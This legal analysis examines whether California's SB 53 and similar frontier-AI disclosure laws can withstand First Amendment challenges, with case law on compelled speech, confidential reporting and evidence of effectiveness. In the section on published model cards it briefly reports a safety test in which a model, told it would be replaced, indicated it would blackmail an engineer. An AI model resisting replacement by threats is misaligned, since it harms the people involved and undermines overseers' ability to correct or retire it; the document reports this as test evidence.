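Required risk assessments and safety frameworks mix fact and opinion, and a court could treat them as either. A test score is a fact, but the frontier AI laws also require a developer to say how it decides when a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and what its risk assessments found. The Ninth Circuit has blocked two other kinds of risk report, one on climate and one on harm to children, because it thought they made companies express opinions.

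A requirement to publish a safety framework and the results of tests run under it has a better than even chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, though it is less likely to survive than a requirement to publish a score. A requirement to forecast a catastrophe or defend the release of a risky model would probably fail.

### Four duties that are easy to confuse

A duty to publish whatever safety framework a developer already follows would be the easiest to defend, because the developer has chosen the content and the state requires it only to disclose the rules under which it builds and sells its product. The Ninth Circuit left open whether such a duty is constitutional in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the case on social media reports. However, a developer with no framework would have nothing to publish.

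California's SB 53 avoids that problem by requiring large developers to write a framework and follow it. Much of this regulates conduct. Following a plan to guard model weights means guarding them, and the First Amendment does not protect a developer's freedom to leave them unguarded. But the developer must also describe its approach in writing. A company whose founders regard AI catastrophe as science fiction would have the strongest objection, because it would have to publish a plan for managing a risk they do not believe in.

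*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company skeptical of those risks could say that it sees little to manage. The statute leaves less room for that answer because the framework must describe how the developer approaches thresholds and safeguards.

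SB 53 also lists ten topics that the framework must cover. State-chosen topics were a large part of the problem in *X Corp.*, where platforms had to say whether and how they defined hate speech and misinformation. Most of SB 53's topics are procedural: who reviews a release, how staff respond to an incident, how the company protects its models from theft. A company can describe these procedures without joining a political argument. It is harder to stay neutral when explaining at what point a model could cause a catastrophe, or how likely it is to get around human oversight.

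Finally, a law could make a developer state a conclusion, such as whether its model poses a catastrophic risk. SB 53 comes close to requiring this, since a large developer must summarize the assessments it carried out under its own framework, and their results. The summary will contain a conclusion if the framework calls for one, but the developer can report just the scores if the framework calls only for tests.

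The July 2025 version of the bill, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also analyzed, required more disclosure. If releasing a model "would pose a catastrophic risk", the developer would have had to publish its reasons for releasing it anyway, how it reached the decision, and the limitations of the assessments behind it. To comply, a company would first have had to concede that its product could cause a catastrophe, which is close to the confession that the D.C. Circuit objected to in the conflict-minerals case. The September version dropped this duty, which probably makes the law less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

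### The argument that they compel opinion

A challenger would start with *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the 2026 ruling against climate-risk reports, in which the court objected partly to required predictions. An assessment of catastrophic risk also requires them, because the developer has to guess what strangers will do with a model that may be only weeks old. Unlike an insurer estimating the risk of house fires, the developer has few if any past disasters large enough to meet the statute's definition to check its guess against.

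Even disclosures about procedure could be treated as opinion. At the hearing in the climate case, according to FBT Gibbons, one judge asked how a company could discuss its governance and risk-management systems without making evaluative judgments. SB 53 also covers governance and risk management. FBT Gibbons also observed that the climate-risk law mainly required a public narrative rather than a measurement. A safety framework is nearly all narrative.

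Like SB 53, the law that required the blocked reports on harm to children combined risk assessment with steps to reduce the risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the duty to identify "harmful" content raised concerns about censorship and about editorial judgment over other people's speech. A developer could argue that its models also produce text, and that deciding which answers about viruses are dangerous is an editorial judgment.

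That comparison is weaker than it first appears. The dangers that SB 53 covers, such as expert-level help in making weapons, are very different from the posts about eating disorders that worried the Ninth Circuit, and instructions for making nerve gas are hard to describe as a disfavored point of view.

A challenger would do better to argue that the subject is scientifically disputed, and could quote the legislature's own staff. According to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, experts disagree considerably about the extent of the risk from rogue or deceptive AI, partly because there is little evidence. The analysis groups loss of control with "less-established" risks that are still under debate. California would answer that this disagreement is a reason to collect information. That is a sensible reason to pass a disclosure law, but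 it does not make a developer's view of the risk uncontroversial.

### The argument that they compel fact

California's most useful reply is that a frontier developer reports on its own product. SB 53 requires the developer to disclose what its model can do and how it controls the model, whereas the climate-risk law required companies to disclose how climate change might harm them. The developer built the model, ran the tests and holds the results, which the state cannot work out from public averages as it could suppliers' emissions.

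In the Oregon drug-price case, the Ninth Circuit treated the required reports as commercial speech because they involve "product-specific economic information" about drugs on the market, according to a court summary reprinted by PhRMA (2026). An AI developer's risk summary is just as specific to a product, although it describes dangers rather than economic information.

California would also point out that SB 53 lets developers choose their own methods, thresholds and words, whereas the climate-risk law made companies use a framework the state selected. But the law in *X Corp.* also let platforms define hate speech however they liked, or not at all, and their reports still counted as opinion. This freedom will therefore help California only if the court also accepts that SB 53's topics are less divisive than those in *X Corp.*

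A more ambitious argument is that a company states a fact when it reports what it concluded. The statement "On May 3, our safety committee concluded that the model needed extra safeguards" is either true or false, and the minutes of the meeting would show which.

This argument is too broad on its own, because any opinion can be restated as a fact about who holds it. Whether a shop owner opposes abortion is also a question of fact, but no court would let a state make her post the answer in her window. The *X Corp.* panel refused to treat an opinion as commercial speech merely because a company had written it into a policy.

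The argument is much stronger if it covers only conclusions that a company reached while deciding how to make or sell its product. Federal law already requires a carmaker to notify owners when it decides in good faith that a defect affects safety. That decision takes judgment, since a brake that failed in two cars out of 100,000 may or may not point to a defect. Yet in the notice, the carmaker tells owners what it believes about their cars, and a court seems unlikely to call that political speech.

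A skeptical judge could still distinguish the two laws because the carmaker's engineers usually have a broken part to examine, while an AI developer may have only a test score and an argument about what it means. SB 53 also requires the developer to do the assessment, so a developer could object that the state made it form the opinion it must publish. But an order to inspect brakes does not make the inspection report an opinion, and the same should be true of an order to test a model.

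### The share-buyback ruling and what became of it

The closest precedent for treating a company's reasons as fact is the Fifth Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023). The Securities and Exchange Commission had required public companies to explain why they bought back their own shares. A buyback is encouraging for investors if the company thinks its shares are cheap, but not if the aim is to improve an accounting figure on which executives' bonuses depend. The agency wanted investors to be able to tell which reason applied.

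The Chamber of Commerce argued that a company's view of the business benefits of its own actions is subjective and cannot be "purely factual". The court disagreed. In *NetChoice v. Paxton* (2022), it had upheld a Texas law that made social media platforms explain why they removed posts. It read that decision to mean that a company's explanation of why it did something is purely factual. It also thought buybacks were hardly more controversial than content moderation. It read *NIFLA*, the pregnancy-clinic case, as establishing only that abortion is too controversial a topic for *Zauderer* to apply.

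The court therefore applied the lenient *Zauderer* test, and the duty to explain passed. The burden was small because each company would write its own explanation, which would appear only in a securities filing.

In the same opinion, however, the judges found that the agency had broken administrative law by ignoring suggestions for measuring the rule's effects and by failing to show that improperly motivated buybacks were a real problem. They gave it 30 days to correct these defects. The agency asked for more time, the court refused, and the deadline passed. On December 19, in a second *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023) opinion, the court vacated the whole rule without reconsidering what it had said about free speech.

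The free-speech ruling has since lost its main support. In early October 2023, according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2023), the Chamber warned the judges that the Supreme Court had agreed to review the Texas law. The judges replied in a footnote that their earlier decision on that law bound them "unless and until the Supreme Court says otherwise". The Supreme Court vacated that decision in July 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, because the lower courts had not properly analyzed a challenge to the laws in all their applications. Its reason was not that an explanation is an opinion, and it even cited *Zauderer* when it told the lower courts how to examine the duty to explain.

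A state can still cite the buyback ruling's reasoning, but with some caution. The ruling does not bind courts in California, New York or Illinois. The court would have struck down the rule whatever it decided about speech, so a challenger can call its speech analysis unnecessary to the outcome. The parties also did not dispute that the explanations were commercial speech, which is the issue an AI developer would contest most strongly. And the reasoning is difficult to reconcile with *X Corp.*, in which the Ninth Circuit treated platforms' accounts of their own moderation policies as opinion.

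The ruling is most persuasive for a narrow kind of disclosure, in which a company gives its actual reason for something it has already done, such as "We delayed the release because the model failed a security test." A statement like "We expect no serious misuse next year" falls outside this category because it is a prediction, not an explanation of a past action.

### Does it help to define a catastrophe in numbers?

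SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by numbers, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. But Congress had also defined "DRC conflict free", and the court in the conflict-minerals case still struck down the requirement that companies use that phrase.

SB 53 uses its definition more safely than the conflict-minerals rule, which made companies apply a defined label to their products. SB 53's definition tells developers which dangers to assess. Developers don't have to describe a model as catastrophic, or as "not found to be" anything, so readers have no loaded phrase to misunderstand.

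The numbers also keep the subject narrow. Developers do not have to decide whether biased answers or political falsehoods amount to a catastrophe, because those harms fall outside the definition unless they contribute to one of the listed disasters. That keeps the law away from most of the topics that caused trouble in *X Corp.*

The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" and sets the size of the disaster, but not how likely it must be to count as material. Two developers could run the same tests, get the same scores, and still disagree about the chance of a 50-death attack over the next year, with one putting it at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 100,000. Both would have used the statutory definition correctly. They would disagree about how many people would try such an attack, how skilled those people are, and how much a chatbot would help them in a laboratory. Other parts of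 the definition also need judgment, such as whether a model's help is "expert-level" or whether human oversight was "meaningful".

The line is also visibly a political choice. The July 2025 version of the bill set it at more than 100 people and covered harm from either a single incident or a "scheme, or course of conduct". The September version required a single incident, which made it harder to count a long series of AI-run thefts adding up to $1 billion as a catastrophe. Every reporting law needs a threshold and nobody has to endorse this one, so a developer could object only weakly that the state has imposed its own idea of a catastrophe.

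Before an attack, a threshold of more than 50 deaths only makes a forecast more precise. The threshold is most useful afterward, because whether the attack killed more than 50 people is a question of fact, though it may take a long investigation to establish that a model materially contributed.

### A risk summary, sentence by sentence

The table classifies each sentence of an invented summary for an invented model, Heron. The last column applies if the court follows the Ninth Circuit's recent decisions and the state has some evidence that publication is useful.

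| Sentence in the summary | Kind of statement | Could a state require it? |
|---|---|---|
| "In March, an outside firm tested whether Heron could help someone make a biological weapon." | Past fact | Probably, under intermediate scrutiny |
| "Heron answered 81 of 100 virology questions correctly, and a group of human experts averaged 60." | Measurement | Probably, under intermediate scrutiny |
| "Under our framework, a model that outscores the experts needs extra safeguards." | Present fact about a policy | Probably, under intermediate scrutiny, with some doubt after *X Corp.* |
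| "We concluded that Heron could help a biology student grow a dangerous virus." | Inference | In real doubt: intermediate scrutiny if the court sees product-safety information, strict scrutiny if it sees opinion |
| "We added a filter, which blocked 985 of 1,000 dangerous requests in testing." | Past fact and measurement | Probably, under intermediate scrutiny |
| "With the filter, Heron is unlikely to contribute to an attack that kills more than 50 people." | Forecast | Probably not, because strict scrutiny would probably apply |
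| "Heron's benefits to medicine justify the risk that remains." | Value judgment | Almost certainly not, under strict scrutiny |

A court that extends *Zauderer* to web reports could uphold the facts and measurements more easily. If it also followed the buyback ruling, it might treat the conclusion about the biology student as factual too. In the D.C. Circuit, the 2015 ruling would prevent courts from applying *Zauderer* to any part of the summary.

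The conclusion about the biology student is the hardest sentence to classify as fact or opinion. It does not follow from the score, because someone who knows the answers to 81 questions may still be unable to keep a cell culture alive. The developer also made a judgment about how much knowledge matters in a laboratory. But it acted on that judgment by building a filter, so the state could argue that it is asking why the company changed its product, which is close to asking why a company bought back its shares.

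The figure for the filter also involves a small judgment, because somebody had to decide which 1,000 requests were dangerous. That should not matter much if the developer chose the requests for its own testing and explains how it chose them. It would matter more if the state defined "dangerous" to include requests for political propaganda.

A state would lose less than it might expect if it stopped requiring the forecast. The summary already shows that 15 of the 1,000 dangerous requests got past the filter. A reader who also knows Heron's virology score can form a view of the danger, and a state agency can publish its own. But the reader would lose the opinion of the people who know the model best, which matters because the developer's staff may have seen warning signs that no test captures.

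A legislature might try to keep some of that opinion by asking developers to report a decision instead of a forecast. The developer would write, "On April 2, our safety committee found that Heron met the framework's conditions for release." This is a fact about what the company did. A judge might reply that the committee could not have made the finding without predicting what would happen after release. Whether that is true depends on the framework. If it allows release only if a filter blocks at least 98 percent of dangerous requests in testing, the committee only had to check the test result, which was 98.5 percent. If it allows release only if catastrophe is unlikely, the committee had to make a forecast, and the summary would reveal it.

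SB 53 lets the developer choose between those two frameworks, which helps California considerably in court. A company that wrote "unlikely" into its own release rule would struggle to argue that the state forced it to predict. The same choice could make the law less informative, because a cautious lawyer will advise the company to write the rule that reveals less. Some developers may also find that no test score measures what worries them about a model, and they would have to choose between a rule that is easy to report and one they think is right.

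One doubtful requirement could also invalidate the rest of California's law. The Ninth Circuit held the climate-risk law likely unconstitutional in its entirety, as WilmerHale notes, although some of what it required was plainly factual. SB 53's requirements are easier to separate, because the law has a severability clause and lists the contents of a risk summary as separate items. A court that objected to making developers publish their assessments could therefore still let the state require them to disclose the results and the facts about outside evaluators.

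### What developers publish, and whether it weakens their case

SB 53's main duties apply to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

A model card or system card can serve as the report for a new model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so compliance can look much like the earlier voluntary practice. Some of these cards were frank before any law required them. The California committee's analysis cites Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which described an experiment in which researchers told the model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. This result is a fact about a past test. The committee's comment that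 such behavior raises substantial concerns about more autonomous systems is an inference, and the developer could have reported the experiment without it.

The law firm ZwillGen advised that developers might have to make their existing documents more specific and combine their policies into a single framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the state's requirements and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Readers can therefore tell which of the two the state requires.

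No court appears to have decided whether a developer has a weaker objection to compulsory publication of its framework if it had already published the framework voluntarily. The developer does not give up its rights by publishing voluntarily. A company may stop saying something it used to say, or change the wording, and a law that prevents this still compels speech. Publication under the law should not count as consent either, since a company may comply while it sues, as xAI did with its training-data summary.

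A developer's earlier voluntary reports are still useful evidence for the state. A company that publishes safety results to reassure hospitals and banks has an economic motive, which is one sign of commercial speech. xAI has told a court that its model cards are useful to customers. A developer that has issued similar reports for years will also struggle to argue that the work is unduly burdensome, although it can still object to topics the state has added.

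The same history helps the developer if the court applies strict scrutiny. A developer could argue that the voluntary system already works, and in *Sanchez* the Ninth Circuit counted voluntary reporting as a less restrictive alternative. California would reply that a company can abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor releases a better model, and that its legislature found some developers' reports inconsistent or lacking in detail. Those answers are good under intermediate scrutiny but may not be enough under strict scrutiny, where the state would have to explain why it could not pay for independent tests or reward companies that publish.

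Requiring disclosure also changes what developers are willing to write. As ZwillGen points out, misleading statements may now lead to civil liability. The law's good-faith exemption should protect an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong, but a company's lawyers may prefer not to rely on it, and leaving forecasts out of the framework is safer. If developers omit them, the state will receive more of the factual material it can require with the least legal risk, and the public will learn less about what developers expect to happen.

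## Does it matter if the information goes only to the government?

Reporting only to the government reduces the First Amendment problem but does not eliminate it. A developer that reports to an agency in confidence does not have to admit anything to its customers, which removes much of what troubled the D.C. Circuit in 2015. But the Supreme Court has held that a demand for information can violate the First Amendment even if only officials will see the information. A state can also learn about safety without requiring a report, by testing models itself, punishing false claims or bargaining as a customer.

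### A list compiled by the government

In the conflict-minerals case, the manufacturers suggested that the SEC could use information submitted by companies to publish its own list of products it believed were linked to the war. The D.C. Circuit found this plausible in 2014. It reasoned that if a company could determine a product's status from its own tracing, the SEC could do so from the same information, and that investors might find one central list more convenient or trustworthy. The 2015 ruling left this reasoning in place.

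The Supreme Court had made a similar suggestion in *Riley*, the 1988 fundraising case. It held that North Carolina could not make fundraisers recite their figures to donors, but said the state could publish the financial forms that fundraisers already had to file with it. The public would then get the information without fundraisers having to provide it while asking for money.

Neither opinion decides whether a state may demand the underlying information. The manufacturers did not object to submitting it, and *Riley* concerned what fundraisers had to tell donors. A developer could accept that the state may publish its own list of dangerous models and still object to supplying the data.

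Requiring a company to make a statement to an agency is not constitutional merely because the statement goes to the government. The D.C. Circuit struck down the requirement that companies describe products as having "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" in their reports to the SEC as well as on their websites. But those reports were public, because the SEC posts company filings online. The ruling therefore leaves open whether the government could require the phrase in a confidential report, where the objection to a public confession would be much weaker.

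California's yearly report on critical safety incidents will not name developers. A reader might learn that four incidents occurred, but not which companies were involved. If the state named them, the disclosure would be the state's own speech, but developers would argue that their reports to the state had effectively become public disclosures.

### Confidential reports and the First Amendment

The leading case on disclosure only to the government is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California made charities file a tax schedule naming their major donors, generally those who gave more than $5,000 in a year. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, and nearly all had to file the schedule. A free-market foundation and a religious-liberty law center refused because they feared donors would face reprisals and stop giving.

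The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the two charities by six votes to three. It relied on the freedom of association, which the First Amendment protects alongside speech, and on *NAACP v. Alabama*, a 1958 decision that stopped Alabama from obtaining the NAACP's membership lists. The Court applied "exacting scrutiny", which requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important government interest. The majority added that the demand must be narrowly tailored but need not be the least restrictive option, which makes the test somewhat easier to pass than strict scrutiny.

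California lost because its disclosure requirement was not narrowly tailored. The trial judge had not found "a single, concrete instance" in which collecting the schedules before an investigation had helped the state. Officials could have sent a subpoena or an audit letter to a charity they suspected, and they had not considered changing their approach. The Court concluded that the state mainly wanted the convenience of having every charity's information on file.

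The Court struck down the rule even though the disclosures were meant to be confidential, and California had failed to keep many of them confidential. The foundation found nearly 2,000 confidential schedules on the attorney general's website, including dozens on the day before trial. Its expert could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing one digit in a web address.

A frontier developer's report usually names no donors or members, so this reasoning does not apply directly. But the Ninth Circuit has extended part of it to company reports. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the case on harm to children, California pointed out that the state would keep the risk reports confidential. The panel cited the charity case and saw no reason why confidentiality would exempt a duty to create the reports from the First Amendment. It then applied strict scrutiny.

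The D.C. Circuit had been more willing to allow compelled disclosure in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), in which an investment manager objected to filing a quarterly list of its holdings. The court upheld the duty to file, noting that only the SEC would see the list, and said it was too early to rule on whether the list could be made public. That decision would help the government defend a federal AI law requiring confidential reports if a challenge reached the D.C. Circuit.

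Confidentiality could even hurt the state's case. Courts review commercial speech rules more leniently largely because commercial speech informs customers, which a confidential report does not do. California defends its training-data law by arguing that customers want the information, but it cannot make that argument about a report they will never see. A developer could argue that a confidential risk report is not commercial speech, so a law requiring one must pass strict scrutiny.

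The state's best reply is that reports to regulators are a separate and very old category. People file tax returns, and drug makers report serious side effects to the FDA, without courts treating these filings as compelled public speech. If every confidential filing had to pass strict scrutiny, much ordinary regulation could be struck down. That makes the developer's argument unattractive, but *NetChoice* shows that judges will accept a similar argument when a report must include opinions on a sensitive subject.

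### Records, inspections and subpoenas

Inspections and demands for existing documents normally raise questions under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court let the FTC demand reports from salt producers to check that they were obeying an order. An agency's demand is generally valid if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is reasonably definite and the information is relevant.

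In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule requiring hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The Court did not question the duty to keep the registers. By analogy, a state could require a developer to log each safety test and keep the log for five years. The developer would be recording what it did, without composing an assessment for anyone. But the state would learn nothing until an inspector asked for the log, and the inspector would need to know which tests to ask about.

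A subpoena can violate the First Amendment if it exposes protected relationships. First Choice Women's Resource Centers runs anti-abortion pregnancy centers in New Jersey. Matthew Platkin, then the state's attorney general, demanded the names, phone numbers, addresses and employers of most of its donors while investigating whether the group misled people. McDonnell (2026), in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, writes that Platkin's office had received no public complaints about the group. McDonnell is a lawyer at Americans United for Life, which filed a brief supporting First Choice.

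The lower federal courts dismissed First Choice's lawsuit because no state court had yet ordered it to comply. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that the demand itself could discourage donors, whether or not a court later enforced it. Platkin had asked a state court to keep the names confidential, but the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *United States Supreme Court Decision* explains that this request did not remove the harm, because giving the names to the government was itself an injury.

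In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court decided only that First Choice could sue in federal court. It sent the case back for further proceedings without saying whether the subpoena was constitutional. The decision is therefore consistent with the California charity case, in which the justices had named a subpoena as a narrower alternative to collecting every donor list. A targeted demand is usually easier to justify than a universal one, but it still needs a good reason.

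Companies will try to use *First Choice* too. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) suggests that the ruling gives them more leverage to narrow a demand or obtain confidentiality when the demand touches speech or association. The firm also cautions that the ruling does not open every subpoena to immediate challenge in federal court.

### The FTC's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI

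CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reports that the FTC is looking into possible consumer-protection violations and wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The companies have already written most such documents for their own purposes. Handing over an incident log does not make a company adopt the government's view of the incident, so a compelled-speech objection to that request would probably fail.

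*First Choice* would only partly help the companies. The group sued under a federal statute that covers state officials, and the FTC is a federal agency. A company usually resists an FTC subpoena by asking the agency to narrow or withdraw it, then contesting it if the FTC asks a court to enforce it. McDonnell explains that an older case, *Reisman v. Caplin*, had turned away early challenges to federal subpoenas, and that the justices distinguished it partly because the plaintiffs there had claimed only future injuries. A developer that wanted to sue immediately would therefore have to show that the demand was already deterring protected speech or association.

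A developer could more easily argue that some requests burden political association than others. A list of failed safety tests reveals nothing about political associations, but a developer's correspondence with advocacy groups about pending legislation would reveal a good deal, and the groups might stop writing if the government demanded it. A developer could also object if officials opened an investigation to punish it for its opinions.

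Subpoenas give the public much less information than a reporting law does. The FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, and it chooses whom to investigate. Investigations also usually start after something has gone wrong, whereas regular reports may reveal a problem earlier.

### Incident reports and internal-use summaries

The duty to report critical safety incidents to state authorities has a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. It is much better targeted than California's demand for every charity's donor list because it applies only after a specified event. The form mostly asks for facts. Explaining why the event qualifies may take judgment, but a regulator would struggle to process a report without that explanation. The state's interest is strongest for the 24-hour warning of imminent danger, because the police need to know about a threat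 to respond to it.

The summaries of risk from internal use are more vulnerable because they may contain forecasts and are due even if nothing has gone wrong. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers made these assessments confidential instead of public as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns. Confidentiality reduces the harm to developers, but after *NetChoice* the First Amendment still applies to the duty.

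California has a better argument for collecting these summaries in advance than it had for the donor lists. The attorney general received complaints about charities every month and could investigate those. Customers cannot complain about a model that a developer uses only internally, and officials may not know it exists, so they would have difficulty writing a subpoena for it. The duty also covers only a few large developers.

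The developer could answer that the state should ask for test records instead of a written assessment. That would reduce the speech problem, but many companies would like it less, since raw records reveal more trade secrets than an assessment does. Judges will probably uphold the assessment requirement if they see the assessments as reports on technical hazards. They would be less likely to uphold it if the state demanded a forecast of how likely a catastrophe is.

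How officials handle the reports will affect both arguments. If they don't read the summaries, California will be in much the same position as in the charity case. If the summaries leak, attackers could learn about weaknesses in a developer's security. The committee's analysis describes a duty to limit access to reports on internal use to staff who specifically need them, a precaution that evidently wasn't taken with the donor lists.

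When reports are confidential, outside scientists cannot check whether a developer's assessment is sound. If a state office misunderstands a summary or ignores it for political reasons, outsiders may not notice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law also lets members of the public report incidents, so a researcher who sees a model escape control need not rely on the developer to report it. This is a partial safeguard that does not compel anyone to speak.

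### Government tests

If a government tests a model and publishes its findings, the developer does not have to say anything. The government can itself call the model dangerous, even in words it could not force the developer to use.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The weights were available to download, so the office did not need DeepSeek's cooperation. For an unreleased model, it would need the developer's consent or a law requiring access. Such a law would mainly regulate conduct, but the developer could raise Fourth Amendment and trade-secret objections.

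Testing is slow and expensive for an agency that must hire specialists and keep up with frequent new versions. The developer's staff also know things that a short outside test would miss, such as odd behavior during training. The officials who run the tests answer to elected politicians, who may prefer to expose a foreign competitor and keep quiet about a domestic company they support. A statute could reduce that danger by requiring the agency to test every frontier model and publish the results by a fixed date.

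### Punishing false statements

SB 53's ban on false safety claims is easier to defend than its reporting duties because the ban leaves a developer free to say nothing. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court rejected fundraisers' duty to disclose, but in *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003) it unanimously allowed a state to sue fundraisers for fraud for allegedly misleading donors about how much of their money would reach charity. The Court added that merely failing to volunteer that figure was not fraud.

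Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts found no serious cyber risks in its model, when they had found several. A state could punish the developer for that claim, and might get the experts' report by subpoena. But if the developer had never mentioned the tests, a ban on false statements would not make it disclose them.

Such a ban is also harder to apply to forecasts. A hostile attorney general might treat an optimistic prediction about AI as misleading, which would give companies reason to avoid the subject. SB 53's good-faith exemption reduces this risk. A court could still punish a developer that predicted safety while hiding test results that suggested otherwise, but only after the public had relied on the prediction.

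### Disclosure as a condition of sale

A public hospital buying an AI model can ask for the model's test results, as any careful customer would. The developer can decline and lose the sale, so the request avoids most of the compelled-speech problem. The hospital can also ask detailed questions about its own use, such as how often the model invents a drug dose.

The government's power as a customer has limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS. The Court distinguished conditions that define a funded program from conditions that control what recipients say outside it. A state could therefore require a developer to document a model it sells to the state, but would have a weak legal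 case for requiring the developer to endorse the state's AI policy in all its advertising.

Contract terms can also change with each administration. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order lets vendors satisfy part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt (its standing instructions) or evaluations. Another president could drop that term and ask for tests of biological-weapons risk instead, without a vote in Congress.

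What a vendor discloses to a government buyer may not reach the public, because public-records laws often exempt trade secrets. A developer with enough private customers can also refuse to bid, and then the procurement terms produce no information about its models.

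## What proof must the state have that a disclosure works?

How much proof a state needs depends on the test the court applies and the state's stated purpose for the disclosure. The state needs little proof under *Zauderer*. Intermediate scrutiny requires some evidence of a benefit, and strict scrutiny also requires evidence about the alternatives.

The SEC lost its case in 2015 partly because it could not show that conflict-minerals reports would help the Congo. In 2026 California defended part of its climate law with studies finding that companies cut their emissions when they had to report them.

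### How much each test demands

The meat-label case, *American Meat Institute*, shows how little *Zauderer* can require. In 2015, the D.C. Circuit said its full court had upheld the labels as a way to help shoppers choose American products, although the government had declined to assert that aim.

Other courts require more proof, even under *Zauderer*. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court said that a disclosure must address a harm that is "potentially real, not purely hypothetical". In 2025, the Central District of California applied *Zauderer* to the state's emissions law, SB 253, but rejected some of the state's justifications for lack of evidence.

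Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that its measure will relieve a real harm "to a material degree". The evidence can be modest. The Central District of California noted that the Supreme Court has accepted studies, anecdotes and sometimes "history, consensus, and simple common sense". In *Edenfield v. Fane*, which the 2015 majority relied on, the government lost after offering neither studies nor anecdotes.

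Evidence that a disclosure works is less useful under strict scrutiny because the state also needs evidence about the alternatives. A study showing that required reports reduce a harm does not show that voluntary reports would fail to reduce it. The state seldom has evidence about the alternatives because legislatures rarely try them first.

### What the SEC could not prove in 2015

Congress held no hearings on the likely effects of the conflict-minerals provision before passing it. The SEC pointed to hearings on earlier bills about the Congo, but the D.C. Circuit found that those hearings had not dealt with the provision. The SEC had admitted that it could not quantify the benefits. Besides the hearings, it offered little more than statements by two senators and some executive officials, and a United Nations resolution. Congress had told its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office,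 to assess whether the disclosures worked, but the office had not done so by mid-2014.

The majority therefore had to work out for itself how the rule was meant to help. It supposed that some companies would boycott any supplier connected with the region to avoid the heavy cost of compliance, which would reduce armed groups' income and ease the humanitarian crisis. In this account, the rule would work through the expense it imposed on companies.

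The SEC's estimate of $3 billion to $4 billion in initial compliance costs may have been too high. A study cited in the opinion suggested that companies spent roughly $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance in 2014. Even if each hour cost $100, the total would be about $1.3 billion.

The majority also thought the boycott might have made things worse. It cited reports that miners had lost their jobs or much of their pay because companies were avoiding the Congo, and that some had joined the rebels as a last resort. Aloys Tegera and others wrote in a 2014 open letter that tracing schemes had reached only a small fraction of the hundreds of mining sites in the east, and that buyers who had gone "Congo-free" had pushed the rest into illegality or collapse.

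The majority concluded only that the SEC had not proved the rule would work, not that the rule had failed. It acknowledged that some observers expected the rule to help and that testimony at hearings after its passage was divided. The SEC argued that judgments about foreign affairs must often rest on less than concrete evidence, but the majority still required proof.

### What researchers later found in the Congo

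Later research has mostly supported the majority's doubts. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern Congo. GAO compared the territories the rule was likely to affect most with others nearby, using monthly records of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians from July 2004 to December 2022. Its model accounted for lasting differences between territories, events that affected the whole region, and local changes in factors such as mineral prices and rainfall.

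GAO also found that violence had spread around small gold mines. In the average affected territory with gold mines, the chance of at least one violent event in a given month was 43 to 95 percent higher than before the law. GAO did not find a similar rise around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. In eight neighboring countries, violence followed a similar trend to that in other poor countries the rule did not cover.

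The academic studies that GAO summarizes suggest why gold was different:

- Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim (2017) found that armed groups became more likely to loot and to attack civilians in the period before 2013. They suggest that the law displaced the groups from their usual sources of income.
- Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt (2018) found more battles, looting and attacks on civilians in territories with an average number of gold mines.
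- Jeffrey Bloem (2023) found that the probability of conflict roughly doubled through 2016. The number of workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in his data fell by 42 to 51 percent, which may have made joining an armed group more attractive.
- Bok Baik and colleagues (2024) found that after companies began filing reports in 2014, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, but more likely in those with an average number of gold mines.

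Gold is easier to melt and harder to trace, and most Congolese gold goes to jewelry markets in the Middle East and Asia that the SEC's rule does not cover. Armed groups therefore had good reason to shift to gold to keep their income.

The effects of the American law are hard to separate from those of a mining ban that Congo's president imposed in three provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. The ban also put miners out of work, and GAO relied partly on it to identify the most affected territories. The SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the results.

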